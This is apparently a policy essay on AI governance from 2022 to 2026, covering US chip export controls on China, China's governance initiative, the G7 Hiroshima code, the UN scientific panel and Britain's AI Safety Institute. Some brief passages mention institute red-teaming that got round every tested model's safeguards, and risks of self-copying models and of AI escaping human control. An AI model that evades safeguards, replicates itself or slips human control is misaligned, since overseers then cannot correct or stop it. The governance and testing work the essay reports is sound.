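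The best-known argument that the controls failed is based on DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In December 2024 it released V3, a model that rivalled leading American ones, and reported training it on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. Its engineers had written special software to cope with the H800's slow interconnect. But Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence against the 2022 rule than against its replacement. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

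Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes more recent allegations about Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington. The company reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

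China's chip production has grown more slowly than some expected. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2023 that SMIC, China's leading foundry, would soon have the capacity to make millions of AI processors. In June 2025 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports the complaint that controls push China to develop its own chips, but also notes that Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance. This weakens the complaint, because China would probably have built up its own industry anyway, though perhaps with less urgency.

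The evidence suggests that the controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without stopping Chinese companies from training strong models.

### From the H20 to the H200

Biden's officials kept tightening the controls until they left office. In December 2024 they restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and in January 2025 they issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world and limited China's access to foreign cloud services. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, so Chinese companies could still rent computing power from foreign cloud services.

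In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export the H20, but in August it approved sales on condition that the government receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute forbids the bureau to charge fees for export licences.

In January 2026 the administration relaxed the controls much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits. It has the same TPP (15,832) as the H800, which Biden had banned, but much faster memory. American companies could now apply to sell this better chip to China with some chance of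 approval.

The conditions, as written, are fairly strict. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders and will not exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

US officials approved the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to records released by a House committee and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each receive 75,000 chips from Nvidia alone. However, the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia has reportedly stopped sending H200s to China, so it is unclear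 how much computing power China gained.

### The rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 the administration finally acted to restrict the renting of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies operating there.

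Accounts of the starting date differ. Johnson reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences. The bureau's text makes the rule effective on its publication date, 19 November, and gives the 90 days, until 17 February 2027, only to data centres already serving Chinese companies on that scale.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by 15,832 gives the equivalent in H200s:

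12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A cluster of that size, running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but it could match the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek used to train V3 in about five months. The limit would keep a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place for the largest training runs, but the company could still train a model like V3. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to evade the limit by splitting a job between sites.

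### What China proposed

The Global AI Governance Initiative came too soon after the new chip rule to be a reply to it, but parts of its text are plainly about the 2022 controls.

China replied most clearly to the chip controls in the fourth of the eleven points in its Global AI Governance Initiative. It said that every country, large or small, strong or weak, and under any social system, should have the same right to build AI and benefit from it. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and objected to disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not name the United States, but few other governments could disrupt the supply of AI chips.

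Much of the rest could have appeared in a Western document. China calls for testing and assessing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping AI under human control at all times, and protecting people against discrimination and the theft of personal data. It urges major powers to be prudent about military AI but proposes no limits on it.

China's proposal is more distinctive on sovereignty and the role of developing countries. China argues that companies supplying AI abroad should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and strictly obey their laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. It also wants developing countries to have a greater voice and receive help to catch up, and it supports discussions within the United Nations about creating an international institution to govern AI, where every government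 would have a seat.

### How others read it

Supporters of China's proposal thought it addressed a real grievance. Most countries are outside the G7 and have no company able to train a leading model, so they faced rules that others wrote for technology they did not own. China offered them a say in the rules and technical help, and it encouraged developers to share AI under open-source terms. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, later did so on a large scale.

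Critics replied that the principle of equal rights served China's interest in getting chips and committed it to very little. They worried more about the sovereignty clause. China's rules of August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a foreign company that strictly obeyed local law would have to censor its model to comply. The clause would also protect any other government that wanted such censorship. This objection is strong, although companies already have to obey the law wherever they operate.

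In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The resolution called for a non-discriminatory business environment but did not condemn the chip controls, which suggests that China won support for the development side of its programme by leaving out its dispute with the United States.

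### What followed the initiative

In September 2024 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented an action plan on capacity-building that promised ten training workshops, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Such training is useful, but it does little for a country that lacks data centres.

China followed with a broader Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points cover computing infrastructure, data, energy use, common standards and safety, and support the UN's work on AI. Three days earlier, the White House had published a plan to export American AI systems to "countries that join America's AI alliance", a group similar to the kind China had objected to in 2023.

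At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and mentioned the shortage of chips. The organization was still a proposal when Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2025.

China's trade measures have affected American policy more than its diplomacy has. Two days after Xi's speech in 2023, Beijing announced that it would require export permits for some kinds of graphite, a battery material whose supply China dominates. In July 2025 the United States dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures within a day of Washington's announcement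 of the data-centre rule in November 2026, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

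## What did the G7, the UN and Britain each propose?

While China appealed mainly to other governments, the G7 leaders appealed to AI developers, Guterres turned to outside experts, and Sunak relied on government testers.

### The G7's code of conduct

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, at their summit in the Japanese city of that name. On 30 October they published eleven guiding principles for developers of advanced AI, and a code that takes the same eleven points and adds detail to each. Some of the points are general appeals, such as using AI to tackle climate change. The ones that bear most directly on safety ask developers to:

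- test a system at several stages, above all before release, using independent testers as well as their own staff
- look out for faults, incidents and misuse after release, for example by paying outsiders who find weaknesses
- publish a report on every significant new system, including its limitations and the results of red-teaming
- share information about incidents, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies, governments and researchers
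- publish their policies for managing risk and keep them up to date
- store model weights in a secure environment that few people can enter, and watch for threats from insiders

The G7 also listed the dangers that testers should look for. Several match those in the Order: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and models that copy themselves. The G7 added models that train other models, harmful bias, disinformation, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city".

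The G7 code sets no compute threshold and does not define a failed test. Developers are expected to act in proportion to the risk, which they assess themselves. The G7 leaders called it unacceptable to release a system that poses "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but they let each company decide what counts as substantial.

The main objection to the code was that companies had not signed up to it as they had to national commitments. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) noted this, but added that the code might still become the basis of a global agreement. Some companies did endorse it. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) quotes a November 2023 statement in which Anthropic said the code would inform its practices. The best defence of the code is that the G7 agreed it in about five months, while the European Union's AI Act was still unfinished after two and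 a half years.

### What companies reported under the code

In October 2023 the G7 had no way to monitor compliance with the code, but it had committed to developing proposals for one. In March 2024 its ministers turned to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that had already written AI principles. The OECD piloted a reporting framework that summer and launched it in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer 39 questions about how they find risks, protect their systems and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers.

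By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from 2026. Sixteen organisations reported in both rounds, so the reports cover 44 organisations. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta and Mistral AI are not on the list, although Mistral AI was among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report when the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in May.

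The OECD does not check the answers. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, its review of the first 20 reports, found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Larger companies were trying out watermarks and similar tools, but few organisations used them. Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty.

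Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) gave a less favourable outside assessment in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, for which they read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Some of the developers with the most to disclose gave short answers and linked to their own web pages, which they could change later. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework submitted a report.

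The reviewers still thought the exercise was worthwhile, partly because writing a report made companies clarify who was responsible for what. That is useful, but it does little to help outsiders judge whether a model is safe. The companies' objection to ranking makes this harder, because a careless developer has little to fear if nobody can compare its report with others.

Voluntary reporting might matter more as a step towards compulsory reporting. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, call the Hiroshima reports "voluntary, self-attested and unverified", but compare them to companies' early climate reports. Those were also inconsistent until there was a common format that regulators could make mandatory. When Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, the companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors. The precedent is encouraging,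 although carbon emissions are much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

The G7's own interest in the Hiroshima Process seems to have faded. Its leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian, France, in June 2026, a few weeks after the new questionnaire came out (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

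### The UN's advisory body

According to the UN, Guterres chose 39 members from 33 countries for his advisory body, out of more than 2,000 nominations. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists senior executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Sony, serving officials from Spain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and two professors at Chinese institutions. The members also included Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, and Abeba Birhane, an adviser on AI accountability at Mozilla.

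The group had a year to work. Guterres asked it for recommendations on international governance, on a shared understanding of the risks, and on using AI to meet the UN's development goals. He also wanted it to consider how to link the initiatives already under way. His emphasis differed from Sunak's. He declined to go into "doomsday scenarios" and focused on misinformation, surveillance, discrimination and the danger that poor countries would fall further behind.

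The argument for working through the UN is that almost every country belongs to it. A handful of companies and countries hold most of the expertise, as Guterres pointed out, but AI affects people everywhere. The advisory body later examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them and seven had joined all of them. A government also has less reason to enforce a rule it had no part in writing.

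The advisory body could only advise, and the UN can do little about AI without the countries where the big developers are based, so critics could argue that a seat on the body means little. Guterres himself called it only a "starting point". In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, its members considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. They proposed lighter institutions instead, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, and a fund to help poorer countries.

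Within days, governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology adopted at a UN summit that month. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution setting out how both would work, by consensus according to the UN. This was quick for international diplomacy, less than two years after Guterres launched the advisory body, but neither institution had yet begun work.

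### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States demanded a vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN, it lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. American allies in Europe and Asia supported the appointments, as did China. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member.

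The panel's task is to assess evidence and publish a report each year. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who signed opposing documents on AI risk and openness in October 2023. In the preliminary report that the UN (2026) released on 1 July, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI could do. It described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late. It estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

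The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This probably makes it easier for rival governments to accept the findings, but also leaves them free to do nothing. Virginia Dignum, a former member of the advisory body, co-wrote an article for Tech Policy Press arguing that the report had failed to establish the panel's independence.

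The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and adoption.

In the consultations beforehand, groups had disagreed about what the dialogue was for. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups, such as researchers and companies, put safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a later expert meeting were fairly positive about the Geneva session, though some found the discussion abstract. The panel has a three-year term, but the Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

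### Britain's preparations for the summit

Sunak's government focused on frontier AI, its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In the last week of October it published a discussion paper on these models' capabilities and risks. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* lists disinformation, cyberattacks, job disruption, concentrated market power and loss of human control among the risks. Officials also warned that developers lacked incentives to invest in safety, and that a loss of public trust could deprive people of the technology's benefits.

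The government had also asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that did. Officials issued their own guide to good practice in nine areas so that readers could compare the policies with it. Much of the guide resembled the G7 code, but it went further on what it called responsible capability scaling. Under this approach, which leaves companies free to choose their own limits, a developer decides before training which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, and commits to pausing if those safeguards are not ready.

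The most disputed decision was to invite China. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, urged him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security. Sunak replied to such critics in his Royal Society speech that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. His argument was stronger because the summit was about shared dangers rather than sharing technology. An accident with a Chinese model could hurt people in Britain too, and Britain could discuss how to prevent one without handing over anything of military value.

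### Sunak's speech and the argument over which risks matter

In his speech on 26 October, Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons, and that terrorists and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said that in the most extreme and unlikely case, people could lose all control of a superintelligent system.

Sunak had two main proposals. One was an AI Safety Institute, which would examine new models and work out what each could do. Until then only the developers had tested their models, and Sunak did not want them "marking their own homework". He argued that companies competing to release the best model had reasons to hurry, and that only governments could properly assess threats to national security. The institute would build on a £100 million taskforce that already had privileged access to some companies' models.

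He also proposed a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to write a report on the state of AI science. He modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which advises governments on what is known about the climate.

Sunak said Britain should not rush to regulate, because it should encourage innovation by default and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the second reason in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He pointed out that the European Union had made rules for automated data processing in 1995, and that discrimination law applies whatever technology a company uses. This is a good answer where the law can judge a result, such as an unfair refusal of a loan. It is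 less convincing for dangerous abilities that nobody yet knew how to test for, where Sunak's plan to build the expertise first made more sense.

Other critics said the government had its priorities wrong. At a Royal Society event the day before the speech, Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI complained of a focus on "a small basket of speculative risks" at the expense of everyday ones. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher, said the summit would ignore who gains economic power from AI. The Prospect trade union objected that the government had left out workers and unions. Matthias Holweg, also at Oxford, thought fears of extinction were misplaced and worried more about systems that already decided who could get credit or education.

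The government defended itself by saying that it was addressing both near-term harms and extreme risks. Sunak had said the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, and Mittelstadt was relieved that the official papers focused more on near-term harms than he had expected. But the papers were only analysis, while the new money and staff went mainly to testing frontier models, and the summit's agenda had the same priorities.

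Later events partly supported both sides. AI-assisted hacking, which many people considered fairly speculative in 2023, had become a routine concern for governments by 2026. But the critics had good reason to doubt that the institute would keep working on bias. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

### British policy after the summit

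At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak's expert panel led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs. The report appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

The institute has become the most lasting part of Sunak's plan. It tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, in some cases jointly with its American counterpart, and reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had examined. It still has no legal power to demand access to a model or block one. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced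 a bill.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be close to improving itself with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His message was much more urgent than Sunak's assurance that nobody needed to lose sleep.

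Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

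Burnham also offered other countries the institute's help in testing models, and created a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He has kept fairly close to Sunak's position on legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

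That order of events makes British law depend on other governments. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Burnham needs the support of both. He has not yet said how anyone would enforce the compact. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of the proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
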